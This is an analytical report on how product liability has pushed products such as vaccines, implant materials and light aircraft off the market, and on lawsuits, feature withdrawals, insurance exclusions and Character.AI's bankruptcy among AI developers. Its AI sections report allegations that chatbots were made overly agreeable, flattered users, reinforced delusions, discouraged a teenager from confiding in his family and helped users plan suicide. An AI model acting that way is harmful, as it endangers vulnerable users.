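Bayer has not said it will leave the glyphosate business, but it no longer presents lawsuits as its only problem. AgNavigator's *Why Bayer is separating glyphosate from its innovation portfolio* (2026) describes intense competition from low-cost Chinese producers, which dominate world output. If Bayer does sell or close the business, lawsuits will be only part of the explanation, as they were for light aircraft. American farmers could probably still buy glyphosate from its competitors.

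### The cases compared

Two other large companies have recently made similar decisions. In 2022, 3M announced that it would stop making PFAS by the end of 2025. These long-lasting industrial chemicals have contaminated drinking water, and 3M was facing tighter regulatory limits and lawsuits from water suppliers. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling talc-based baby powder in North America in 2020 and worldwide in 2023, blaming falling demand and publicity from lawsuits that linked the powder to cancer.

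| Product and date of exit | Was the harm real? | Did liability cause the exit? | Did the product return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, from the 1970s | Yes, and severe | Partly; health fears, regulation and substitutes also mattered | No |
| Dalkon Shield, 1974 | Yes | Partly; the FDA asked for the withdrawal | No |
| Bendectin, 1983 | Probably not | Yes | Yes, in 2013 under a new name |
| Whooping cough vaccine (DTP), 1984 | Fevers, yes; lasting brain damage, unproven | Yes, for most of the interruption | Yes, within a year; a newer version later replaced it |
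| Copper-7, 1986 | A small risk of infection | Largely | No, but a similar device arrived in 1988 |
| Cessna's piston aircraft, 1986 | In some designs; pilots caused many crashes | Partly; sales had already collapsed | Yes, from 1996, in much smaller numbers |
| Silicone gel breast implants, 1992 | Ruptures, yes; autoimmune disease, probably not | Partly; the FDA's restriction mattered more | Yes, for general use in 2006 |
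| Materials for permanent implants, 1992–94 | In Vitek's jaw implants, yes; in most others, no | Yes | Gradually, after the 1998 Act |
| LYMErix, 2002 | No good evidence | In small part; demand was weak | No |
| Talc baby powder, 2020–23 | Disputed | Largely, through its effect on demand | No; cornstarch replaced the talc |
| Glyphosate for home gardens, from 2023 | Disputed | Yes | No; the brand continues with other ingredients |
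| 3M's PFAS, by 2025 | Yes, for some of the chemicals | Partly; regulation also mattered | No |

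## Statistical studies of liability, innovation and safety

Case histories show what happened to a product after the lawsuits, but not what would have happened without them. Economists try to estimate this by comparing the affected group with a similar group that the lawsuits, or a change in the law, did not affect. If patents for sued products rise 10 percent while patents for comparable products rise 40 percent, the estimated effect of liability is the gap of 30 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Several studies apply this method, or something close to it, to aircraft, vaccines and medical devices.

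### Implant research after the suits against DuPont

The largest measured effect on innovation comes from the withdrawal of implant materials in the early 1990s. Galasso and Luo wrote a program that searched 227,866 US medical device patents for the name of an implanted device together with a word such as "prosthesis" or "graft". They counted one of the patent office's narrow subclasses as an implant subclass if at least 80 percent of its patents matched. They compared these with all other device subclasses from 1985 to 1995, a period centred on Vitek's bankruptcy in 1990. They left out breast and jaw implants because those products had failed, which gave their makers other reasons to stop inventing.

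After 1990, each implant subclass produced about 0.98 patents a year, 36 percent fewer than the roughly 1.54 it would have produced if implants had kept pace with other devices. The 36 percent figure comes from a 2019 draft. In the abstract of the version published in 2022, Galasso and Luo call the effect "large and negative" but give no figure. The shortfall is relative, because patents for other devices were growing quickly and implants did not share fully in that growth.

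Implant patenting by American firms fell significantly even in comparison with foreign firms, which sold in the same American market under the same law but could more easily buy plastic from suppliers outside the United States. This comparison helps separate the effect of the supply problem from two other possible causes, patients' fear of implants in general and implant makers' fear of being sued themselves. Hospital records also show no relative drop in implant operations between 1987 and 1995, which makes patients' fear an unlikely cause.

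The timing is less convincing, because the gap opened in 1990 but the main suppliers did not withdraw until 1992 and 1993. Suits against DuPont over jaw implants had risen from 17 in 1989 to 55 in 1990, so some device makers may have expected suppliers to withdraw. Still, part of the early decline probably had another cause, perhaps the makers' fear of being sued themselves. The gap was four times as large in 1995 as in 1990, and that growth fits the withdrawals much better.

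Companies of every size patented fewer implants, although the six largest cut back less than the rest. Large companies could offer suppliers better insurance or find materials abroad. The number of highly cited patents fell along with the number of rarely cited ones, so the lost inventions included important ones. The suppliers that faced the lawsuits, even DuPont, did not cut their own research on the affected plastics, because nearly all their sales were to other industries.

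Galasso and Luo estimate that the loss of these devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. They multiplied the drop in FDA applications for four common kinds of implant by an estimate of how much patients, hospitals and makers gain when surgeons have one more device to choose from. The $4.1 billion figure assumes that only 20 percent of hospitals would have used each missing device. At typical adoption rates, the loss would have been $11.9 billion. The lower figure isn't a reliable minimum, because the calculation doesn't fully subtract the injuries that some of those devices would have caused. It also applies gains measured between 2009 and 2015 to operations from 1992.

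The recovery in implant patenting after Congress protected suppliers in 1998 is weaker evidence of liability's effect than the earlier fall. Patenting by American firms returned to its old level relative to other devices within four or five years, but device makers had also been finding new suppliers and offering them better contracts. Suppliers invoked the 1998 Act only five times in its first 18 years, winning each time. Patenting did not rise above its old relative level, as it might have if companies had only postponed their inventions, so some of the missing devices were probably permanently lost.

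### Product launches during a mass tort

DuPont was only a supplier, but in most mass torts the defendant made the product itself. Galasso and Luo studied this more common situation in 2024. They followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020 and recorded, for each year and each of a firm's product categories, such as a type of heart valve, whether the firm applied to the FDA to sell a new product. They matched these records to 37 groups of federal lawsuits, containing 215,483 cases against 16 of the firms.

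In the categories that eventually attracted mass litigation, a firm had a 37 percent chance of applying for at least one new product in a year without active suits. During litigation, that chance fell by about 40 percent, to roughly 22 percent. Litigation typically lasted about seven years, so a defendant had about one fewer year with a new product application. Competitors in the same category that had not been sued also slowed down, by about half as much. Defendants did not slow down in their other product lines.

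The slowdown in applications began quickly and lasted until the suits ended, whether they were short or long. Applications recovered from about the second year afterward. Firms seem to have been waiting for the litigation to end rather than taking the time needed to design something safer. Defendants' patenting in the affected fields rose during the litigation, and a larger share of it concerned safety, so research continued while launches slowed. One likely reason is that firms feared a redesign would become evidence against the old product, a worry industry insiders described to Galasso and Luo. The slowdown was about as large when defendants won as when they settled, although only a minority of the cases ended in a clear victory.

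Dangerous products attract lawsuits and may also be hard to improve, so launches might have slowed even without lawsuits. Galasso and Luo therefore looked for differences in litigation that had little to do with how dangerous a product was. One came from an FDA programme that let makers of certain devices report injuries and malfunctions in quarterly summaries. The agency kept 5.8 million of these reports out of its public database between 1999 and 2019. Lawyers search that database for potential clients, and litigation rose with the number of public reports but not with the number of hidden ones. The other came from a 2008 Supreme Court ruling that protected devices approved under the FDA's strictest review from many state claims. Suits over those devices fell compared with suits over risky devices that had gone through a lighter review.

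Both comparisons supported the finding that litigation reduced launches, and the estimated effects were larger than in the simple comparison. However, when Galasso and Luo allowed for separate trends at each firm in very narrow technology fields, the estimated effect halved and was only just statistically detectable. Only 28 of the 2,089 product categories had faced lawsuits, so a few unusual cases could also have strongly influenced the results.

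Devices introduced during and after litigation seem to have been safer. They had fewer reports of injury and death, and such reports made up a smaller share of all reports. Nobody had data on how many patients received each device, so fewer reports could mean fewer patients. The smaller share of serious reports is better evidence, provided doctors did not start avoiding the new devices for their sickest patients.

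The study also found no sign that litigation made firms leave a category permanently. Galasso and Luo counted a firm as gone if it had made no new applications for five years, which measures inventing rather than selling. They also chose the firms mainly for their size and sales after 2000, so the sample could not include a company like Vitek, which lawsuits destroyed in 1990. The result therefore provides some evidence about large, diversified companies, which can wait for a lawsuit to end, but very little about whether small ones survive.

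### When liability goes with more research

In some studies, companies that faced more liability did more research. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Firms that paid more for liability insurance generally spent a larger share of their sales on research. At the average level of liability cost, the effect raised that share by 15 percent, for example from 2 percent of sales to 2.3 percent. The link was stronger for research into products than into manufacturing processes, as one would expect if firms were trying to avoid lawsuits over product design.

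A company that develops new and risky products will spend a lot on research and pay high insurance premiums, even if the premiums don't influence the research. This could explain the link between premiums and research spending, and it is hard to rule out because Viscusi and Moore compared different firms instead of following the same firms through a change in the law.

Galasso and Luo avoided that problem in an earlier study, published in 2017, by using changes in state law that limited malpractice suits against doctors. They report that medical device patenting then fell significantly in the states that made these changes, compared with others. Their explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits will pay for devices that reduce the risk of injury, and inventors respond to that demand. The demand weakens when doctors have less to fear. This is good evidence that liability can encourage safer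 technology, but the liability fell on the doctors who used the devices, not on the companies that made them.

Viscusi and Moore also found that more liability went with more research and more new products at low and moderate liability costs, but with less of both at very high costs. This finding is more useful for understanding market exits. A modest threat of liability gives a firm a reason to improve its product, but when the threat is large compared with what the product could ever earn, the firm does better to stop selling it. DuPont's sales to implant makers and the whooping cough vaccine in 1984 both belong at that upper end. An average across all manufacturers is a poor guide to companies in that position.

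### What pilots did after losing the right to sue

Liability can also change how customers behave. Someone who expects compensation for an accident has slightly less reason to avoid one, an effect economists call moral hazard. It is hard to measure because a change in the law usually affects makers and customers at the same time. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, separated the two effects by using the 18-year limit in the 1994 aircraft Act. When an aircraft passes the limit, its owner loses most rights to sue the maker, but the maker settled the design long before.

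Suppose an aircraft inspection costs the owner $700 and removes a 1 percent chance of a $100,000 loss. It is worth doing because it prevents $1,000 of expected harm. An owner who expects to recover 60 percent of any loss from the maker gains only $400 from the inspection and may skip it. If the Act bars that recovery, the owner gains the full $1,000 and has the aircraft inspected. The maker's incentive to prevent the same loss falls from $600 to nothing, but that makes no difference to an aircraft it designed in the 1970s.

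In their 2008 draft, Helland and Tabarrok drew 20,000 aircraft from a register of more than 210,000 and followed them from 1982 to 2003, allowing for each aircraft's age, model, year of construction and use. Half the sample had been in an accident, so they weighted the results to match the real fleet. About 70 percent of aircraft were already over 18 when the Act passed, and their risk of an accident fell by 11.2 percent compared with younger aircraft. Aircraft that turned 18 in later years provided a second test, and their risk fell by 11.6 percent. When Helland and Tabarrok repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the Act in 1987, the effect disappeared. In *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), Tabarrok gives the published estimate as 13.6 percent.

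Several changes in behaviour could explain the fall. Owners retired some of the affected aircraft, reducing the share in active use by about 5 percent, and pilots flew them much less at night. To study precautions, Helland and Tabarrok looked at accidents that the FAA had blamed on weather alone, because a sudden storm should catch careful and careless pilots about equally. In these accidents, crews who had lost the right to sue were more likely to have worn seat belts, filed a flight plan and had a recent inspection.

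The effect on deaths is less certain. In the draft, Helland and Tabarrok estimate that an 11 percent fall in accidents would mean about 150 fewer accidents and 58 fewer deaths a year. When they divide accidents by severity, however, only minor ones clearly declined. That is plausible, since fear of dying should matter more to a pilot than any lawsuit. But if serious accidents did not decline, the estimate of 58 fewer deaths is doubtful. They also estimate that minor accidents fell by nearly 100 percent, which they themselves think is too large. According to Tabarrok, the published version shows a decline in both minor and major accidents that did not involve mechanical failure.

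Some of the improvement came from people flying less, which is a loss to those who would have enjoyed the flights. Tabarrok also notes that the Act left pilots and owners with more of the legal burden. An injured passenger who can no longer sue Cessna can still sue the pilot. If that threat made pilots more careful, part of the improvement is evidence that liability, in this case the pilot's, makes flying safer.

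The study provides almost no evidence about how makers design aircraft, because its method depends on the design staying the same. Economists would have to compare aircraft developed under different rules to learn whether liability improves design. The Act is a poor test of that because it left makers liable for the first 18 years of every new aircraft. Makers can also sometimes fix old aircraft. Beech repaired the V-tail Bonanza after the kind of verdict that the Act would normally have blocked.

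Helland and Tabarrok warn that their result may not apply to other products, because aviation is heavily regulated and pilots have plenty of safety information. Pilots can also choose when to fly and how often to have the engine checked. A child receiving a vaccine or a patient with a heart valve can do little to make the product safer, so taking away their right to sue would not improve safety as much.

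### Vaccine prices, use and research

*Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines* (Manning, 1994) attributed most of the rise in the price of the DTP vaccine to liability. The drug industry newsletter Pink Sheet reported that, after the 1986 Act, suits against DTP suppliers fell from 255 in 1986 to 50 in 1989, and that the vaccine then cost 13 percent less than in 1986, even with a new tax of $4.56. If the 1986 list price was $11.40, the new price was about $9.90, and the amount the maker kept fell by more than half, to about $5.35. That drop supports Manning's estimate.

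Liability works like an insurance policy that the maker must include with every dose of vaccine. The dose costs more, but the buyer gets a chance of compensation. If parents thought the insurance was worth its price, demand should have risen enough to offset the higher cost. Manning (1996), in *Is the Insurance Aspect of Producer Liability Valued by Consumers?*, found that demand did not rise and may have fallen. He estimated that by 1985 the change in liability had reduced the number of children properly immunised with the DTP and polio vaccines by about 1 million, at a time when about 3.6 million children were born in the United States each year.

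Publicity about brain damage probably caused some of the missing immunisations, because a parent who believed the television reports might have refused the vaccine at any price. The estimate has to separate this effect from that of the lawsuits. Manning's conclusion that parents placed no value on the insurance is open to the same objection, because fear of the vaccine could have hidden a small rise in demand.

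To explain why vaccine makers left the market, Danzon and Pereira (2011), in *Vaccine Supply*, point to the large costs a maker must commit before selling any doses and to the small number of big buyers. Suppose two companies have each spent $50 million on a factory and can make a dose for $2. A buyer who wants most of the country's supply can get them to undercut each other until the price is close to $2. Neither company then recovers its $50 million, and the one with the worse product or higher costs leaves the market. Danzon and Pereira's analysis of actual exits supports this account and finds no significant effect from government purchasing, which weakens one of the usual explanations for the industry's decline. Competition of this kind would have left most vaccines with one or two makers even without lawsuits.

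*What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023) examines how the 1986 Act affected vaccine output and research. It compares four childhood vaccines protected by the Act with about a dozen others between 1980 and 1995. Makers distributed about 4 million more doses a year of each protected vaccine than the comparison predicted, and most of the increase came three or more years after the law changed. There was no clear change in prices or the number of clinical trials.

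The comparison group is flawed because it includes separate vaccines against measles, mumps, rubella and whooping cough, which the Act also covered. Doctors could replace several of these with a combined vaccine from the protected group. That switch would make the combined vaccines appear to gain from the Act even if no more children were vaccinated. A change in research is also hard to detect from only four vaccines, so the lack of a rise in trials is weak evidence that the Act failed to encourage research.

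Kim and colleagues found much larger effects when Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began paying for more vaccines. Makers distributed up to 20 million more doses a year of each affected vaccine and ran about three more clinical trials. The 1986 Act protected makers from lawsuits but did not provide customers. Finkelstein had found earlier, in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, that policies to increase the use of existing vaccines were associated with 2.5 times as many trials of new ones. The Act was one of the policies she studied, so her results differ somewhat from those of Kim and colleagues on whether liability protection encouraged research. In both studies, makers invested more when they expected to sell more.

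### Why manufacturers report something worse

Engineers and executives usually describe much greater damage than these studies detect. Peter Huber and Robert Litan collected industry accounts in *The Liability Maze* (1991), and Hunziker and Jones published another collection in 1994. Galasso and Luo conclude from these accounts that the effects depend heavily on the industry and that systematic evidence is scarce. The accounts still contain details that can't be learned from patent counts.

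Peterman, for example, wrote that aircraft makers had become reluctant to do joint research with universities because university staff sometimes testified against them as expert witnesses, using the results. Some companies destroyed old engineering records that the law did not require them to keep, so engineers who returned to an abandoned idea had to repeat the work. One maker moved the controls for its landing gear and wing flaps to positions that the FAA had recommended, and then faced a claim that the new positions had confused a pilot. In another case, a mechanic installed the control surfaces on the wings the wrong way round, bending the brackets to make them fit, and the plaintiffs argued that the design should have prevented this.

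Peterman also acknowledged that lawsuits made engineers pay more attention to how parts fail and to whether people could survive a crash, and that those who had faced hostile questions in court became better engineers. Yet he concluded that little if any of the improvement in aviation safety came from litigation. He may have been right about accident rates, but his own examples suggest that lawsuits changed how engineers worked.

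The statistical studies and the testimony partly measure different things. Galasso and Luo's 2024 study found that companies facing mass torts delayed new products but their patents did not decline, so a manager who reports delays and a researcher who finds no drop in patents can both be right. A manager in the affected division also sees the worst of the damage, because the slowdown rarely spreads to the rest of the firm. And a statistical average includes both the products that companies cancelled because of liability and the safer products that rivals developed for the same reason, while a company can list its own cancellations more easily than it can count its rivals' safer products.

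Witnesses also choose what to emphasise. Much of the testimony on implants came from device makers who were asking Congress for protection, and Peterman's chapter argued that liability was wasting engineering talent. One cost he cited is easy to misread, because a company that spends half as much on lawsuits as on engineering has not necessarily cut its engineering by that amount. The money might otherwise have gone to shareholders or lower prices. Measuring the loss to research would require knowing what the company would have spent on it without the suits.

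The statistical studies are poorly suited to measuring market exits. They work best when many products differ in how much liability they face, but exits are rare and may affect a whole industry at once. Nearly all light aircraft makers faced the same law at the same time, so there is no obvious comparison group for the collapse in production. Studies that count new patents or product applications also cannot detect the withdrawal of an old product, such as the drug Bendectin. In such cases, sales records and company documents are better evidence than a regression.

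Testimony and statistics can be compared directly only where both cover the same event, and the best example is the shortage of implant materials. At the Senate hearing in 1994, Paul Citron of the device maker Medtronic predicted "inexorable declines" in innovation unless Congress protected suppliers. Patent counts later showed a decline. It is impossible to know whether it would have continued, because Congress did act and patenting recovered.

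## Liability pressure on AI developers so far

Injury lawsuits against AI developers are only a few years old, too recent for researchers to study their effects with patent counts or sales records. The evidence so far comes from the suits, features developers have stopped offering, one bankruptcy and insurers' terms. Copyright claims are separate because they concern ownership of text and images, not harm to users.

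### The families' suits

Character.AI is an app on which people talk to chatbots that play characters, most of them created by other users. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had been struggling with his mental health, killed himself after long and intimate conversations with one of these characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders, both former Google engineers, had returned to Google in 2024 under a deal worth $2.7 billion to their company, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

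In May 2025, federal trial judge Anne Conway dismissed only a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the rest of the case proceed, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The claims against Google survived because Garcia alleged that Google had given the startup access to its cloud infrastructure and played a substantial part in building its models into the app. Google said that it was entirely separate from the startup and had not designed or managed the app.

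Google, like DuPont after Vitek failed, was a supplier with far more money than the company that sold the product, but it settled instead of fighting for years as DuPont did. In January 2026 all the defendants reached an agreement with Garcia and settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. They did not disclose the terms. The cases ended before any jury decided whether the app's design caused a death or how much its maker would owe for one.

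The best-known suit against OpenAI is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in California in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had pointed him towards help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. The chat logs are unusually direct evidence of what ChatGPT told him, though they cannot show what he would have done without it.

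By October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In November Google was sued over allegations that its chatbot, Gemini, had helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026). The number of suits is still tiny compared with the number in the talcum powder litigation.

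### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability applies only to products. Courts have traditionally exempted services to protect people such as doctors and architects who sell their professional judgement. Sharkey cites a California court that defined a product as a physical article made by a manufacturing process, which would exclude nearly all software. Character Technologies relied on this idea, arguing that its chatbot was software and not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

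Judge Conway partly rejected the argument. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, she treated the app as a product if the alleged defect lies in its design and not in the ideas or expression inside it. Under this test, the lack of an age check is a design defect, while a fictional character's opinions are expression. Many cases will be harder to classify. For example, a chatbot's tendency to agree with a suicidal user shows up only in its words but results from the developer's training choices. Conway also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech.

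Judges had already reasoned similarly about social media, looking at what a feature does rather than whether the platform calls itself a service. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, takes *Garcia* as a sign that courts are extending this approach to AI systems. But the ruling came from one trial judge before either side had presented evidence. It binds no other court, and because the case settled, no appeals court can confirm it.

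A ruling like this matters even without a verdict, because a defendant that cannot get a case dismissed early must hand over documents and prepare for trial. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog, law professor Eric Goldman wrote that such early victories might give plaintiffs false hope, or that plaintiffs' lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". Neither outcome had happened by December 2026.

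*Garcia* also raised the question of who is liable when one company builds on another's model. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* notes that the case treated Google as a possible component maker. Sharkey would go further, relying on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, in which the Supreme Court held that a turbine maker could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. She suggests that, by analogy, the developer of an image generator might have to add warnings or safeguards once it learns that customers are retraining the model to make abusive images of children.

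A 2024 EU directive defines software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and its preamble names AI systems. Member states must apply the directive to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free open-source software supplied outside a business. It also excludes mere information, such as the contents of an e-book, so European courts may have the same difficulty as Conway in separating a chatbot's design from its words.

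Under the directive, an injured person must still prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. But a judge can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the judge can presume a defect or causal link that the injured person has shown to be likely. Medically recognised psychological injuries count. A developer is also responsible for defects introduced by its updates, which matters for products that change every few weeks. The directive does not provide for punitive damages, and the losing side pays legal costs in most EU countries, so a claim there should usually threaten a developer less than one in the United States.

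### Suits by state governments

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June, and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They say ChatGPT then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases encouraged people to harm themselves or others.

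OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the company also said nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. An average is of little use in judging the allegations, which concern a small number of people who may have used ChatGPT for hours.

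The states are suing under consumer protection laws, which forbid companies to mislead the public. A state can generally win a penalty for a false claim about safety without proving that the product injured any particular person, so it avoids the difficulty that defeated the families in the Bendectin cases. Many of these laws set a penalty for each violation, so the total can grow quickly when a product has millions of users in one state.

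Some of the states also want the courts to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) describes their objection in its headline. Courts may well refuse such a broad order, but if one granted it, OpenAI could not raise its prices and continue, as a company facing only damages can.

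The closest precedent is the litigation against Meta over children's use of Facebook and Instagram. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to end a trial over social media addiction and settle claims by nearly every state. YouTube had confidentially settled another case a month before trial (Patton, 2026, *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial*). Meta added safety measures for children and stayed in the market. The campaign against OpenAI is smaller so far. Eight attorneys general, all Republicans except Arizona's, sued OpenAI in October 2026, while 42 took part in the litigation against Meta in 2023.

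### Features and age groups that developers have given up

Character.AI made the clearest withdrawal, announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. It began limiting their chat time until the ban took effect in late November. Several families were suing by then, but the company cited news reports and questions from regulators, not the suits. Forty-four attorneys general had written to chatbot companies about children that August, the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry in September, and senators had just introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The suits had produced much of the publicity that alarmed these officials, so the causes of the withdrawal are hard to separate, as they were for the Dalkon Shield.

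The ban probably cost Character.AI little. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that state attorneys general count more than 21 million American accounts on the platform and say that 2.1 million, about one in ten, belong to minors. Monthly subscription revenue reached $2.8 million in August 2026, well after the ban, though increased marketing contributed to this. Like Bayer with home gardeners, Character.AI gave up the customers who brought most of the legal trouble and kept the rest. The ban did not end its legal problems, because the suits concerned earlier conversations. Kentucky's attorney general also sued the company and its founders.

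Other developers have made smaller withdrawals.

| Developer and date | What it gave up | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2023 | ChatGPT in Italy, for about four weeks | Regulator: an order from the Italian privacy authority |
| Meta, June 2024 | The European launch of its AI assistant, until March 2025 | Regulator: the Irish privacy authority |
| Google, late 2025 | Public access to its Gemma model through one web tool; developers could still use it | Reputation: a senator complained that it had invented a sexual misconduct allegation about her |
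| Character.AI, November 2025 | Open-ended chat for under-18s | Regulators and publicity, with suits pending |
| Meta, January 2026 | AI characters for teenagers, until a new version was ready | Publicity and suits over child safety |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | The GPT-4o model in ChatGPT | Mostly low use; families had blamed this model |

GPT-4o's retirement shows how hard it is to tell whether liability drove a product off the market. When OpenAI first removed the model in 2025, users complained, and the company restored it for paying customers. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI argued that the model flattered users and encouraged unhealthy attachment. When OpenAI later retired it, the company said that only about 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. The lawsuits gave OpenAI a reason to drop GPT-4o, but it also had commercial reasons, since it already had newer models to offer.

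Regulatory pressure and concern for reputation explain most of the cases in the table better than damages do, and every developer listed kept its main product on the market. In both European cases, regulators were concerned with personal data rather than injury.

### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. A court filing listed high costs first, then "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million.

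The accounts suggest that lawsuits were not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. From January to August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so it was losing at least $4 million a month before legal costs. Its total operating loss was $8 million to $9 million a month (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*). Legal costs can therefore explain at most about half of the loss, and that half also includes marketing and all other expenses. The company said that the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*).

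Lawsuits may have done more damage by frightening investors. A startup that loses money every month needs continued funding, and Rijo reports that the suits and regulators drove investors away. A possible claim of unknown size can deter investors before any court awards damages. But investors also had commercial reasons to stay away, since computing alone cost more than customers paid. The founders and dozens of other employees had left in 2024, and more staff quit later because they doubted the company would last.

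The Character.ai app has so far stayed in operation through its maker's bankruptcy. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a company statement, reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction with an offer of more than $32 million for the platform and plans to keep it running. Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims. The buyer will not receive the accounts of under-18 users. Forty-two attorneys general had tried to block the sale because of children's private conversations, and the court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

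If the court approves, the two bids will bring in a little over $52 million for Character.AI, which investors valued at $1 billion in 2023. The company was easier to sell than Piper, partly because it had already settled the best-known injury suits and partly because a bankruptcy sale usually frees the buyer from the seller's old debts. Liability helped to ruin the owners, but the product stayed on the market, as also happened at Johns-Manville.

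### Insurers step back

News emerged in November 2025 that three large American insurers, AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley, had asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from business policies. Berkley's exclusion was especially broad and applied to any actual or alleged use of AI, including in products the customer sells. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. A senior executive at the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a single fault in a widely used model that caused 10,000 losses at once. The same problem of linked claims made product liability so hard to insure in the 1980s.

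From January 2026 insurers could also use standard exclusions from Verisk, which writes policy wording for much of the American industry. One version removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and claims such as defamation that arise from generative AI. Another removes cover only for claims such as defamation. The forms are optional, so their effect depends on how many insurers adopt them and whether those insurers offer to restore the cover at a higher price.

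Specialist insurers have started to fill the gap. Munich Re has sold cover for the failure of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than promised. These policies mainly suit businesses that use AI and can measure its error rate, and are a poor fit for a developer facing lawsuits over suicides.

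The exclusions also mainly affect companies that build or use AI products, not the model developers. A hospital or small software firm that cannot insure an AI tool may decide not to buy it, and developers would then lose sales even if nobody had sued them.

AI developers bear most of their liability risk themselves. Press reports in October 2025 said OpenAI had up to $300 million in insurance for AI risks, although one person with knowledge of the policy said the amount was much lower. OpenAI had also discussed setting aside investors' money for claims and starting its own insurance company. Even $300 million is a sixtieth of what Meta agreed to pay in August 2026.

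### What the largest developers could afford

Meta had about $200 billion in revenue in 2025, so its $18 billion settlement equaled roughly a month of revenue. Alphabet, which owns Google, had about twice Meta's revenue. Both can pay for AI with advertising revenue, and a settlement of that size would not force either to stop selling a chatbot.

OpenAI has less protection. Its annualized revenue was just over $20 billion at the end of 2025, so $18 billion would have taken nearly all of it. The company has grown since, but it has also relied on new investment to cover its losses. According to Koebler, Character.AI failed while its larger rivals did not because OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly raised new money. OpenAI is therefore vulnerable to a loss of investors' confidence, and a run of large verdicts could raise its cost of funding well before it ran out of cash to pay them.

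Companies' formal warnings give little idea of the size of the risk. Alphabet and Microsoft tell shareholders in their annual reports that AI could bring lawsuits, regulation and harm to their reputations, but they do not estimate how much these could cost. Such warnings are easy to write and protect a company if shareholders later complain that it hid a danger.

No leading developer has withdrawn its main chatbot from the United States because of injury suits. They resemble the large medical device makers that Galasso and Luo studied in this respect.

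## Where the comparison with AI developers holds and where it fails

In the earlier cases, liability drove products off the market when claims were large compared with sales, when old units kept producing new claims, or when a supplier earned too little from a risky use to justify defending lawsuits over it. The outcome also depended on how much of the product's benefit the maker could charge for, how well courts could tell which injuries the product had caused, and what alternatives buyers had. Frontier AI developers meet several of these conditions for particular uses of their models, but few for their business as a whole.

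### How large the claims would have to be

The figures for aircraft, vaccines and implant materials allow a rough comparison of what liability cost with what the product earned.

| Product | Liability cost compared with sales | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Light aircraft, 1979 | At most 7 percent | Makers kept selling |
| Light aircraft, mid-1980s | 60 to 90 percent, by the makers' own figures | Cessna and Beech closed most of their single-engine lines |
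| DTP vaccine at its old price of ten cents | One verdict exceeded a year's national sales | Two of three suppliers suspended distribution |
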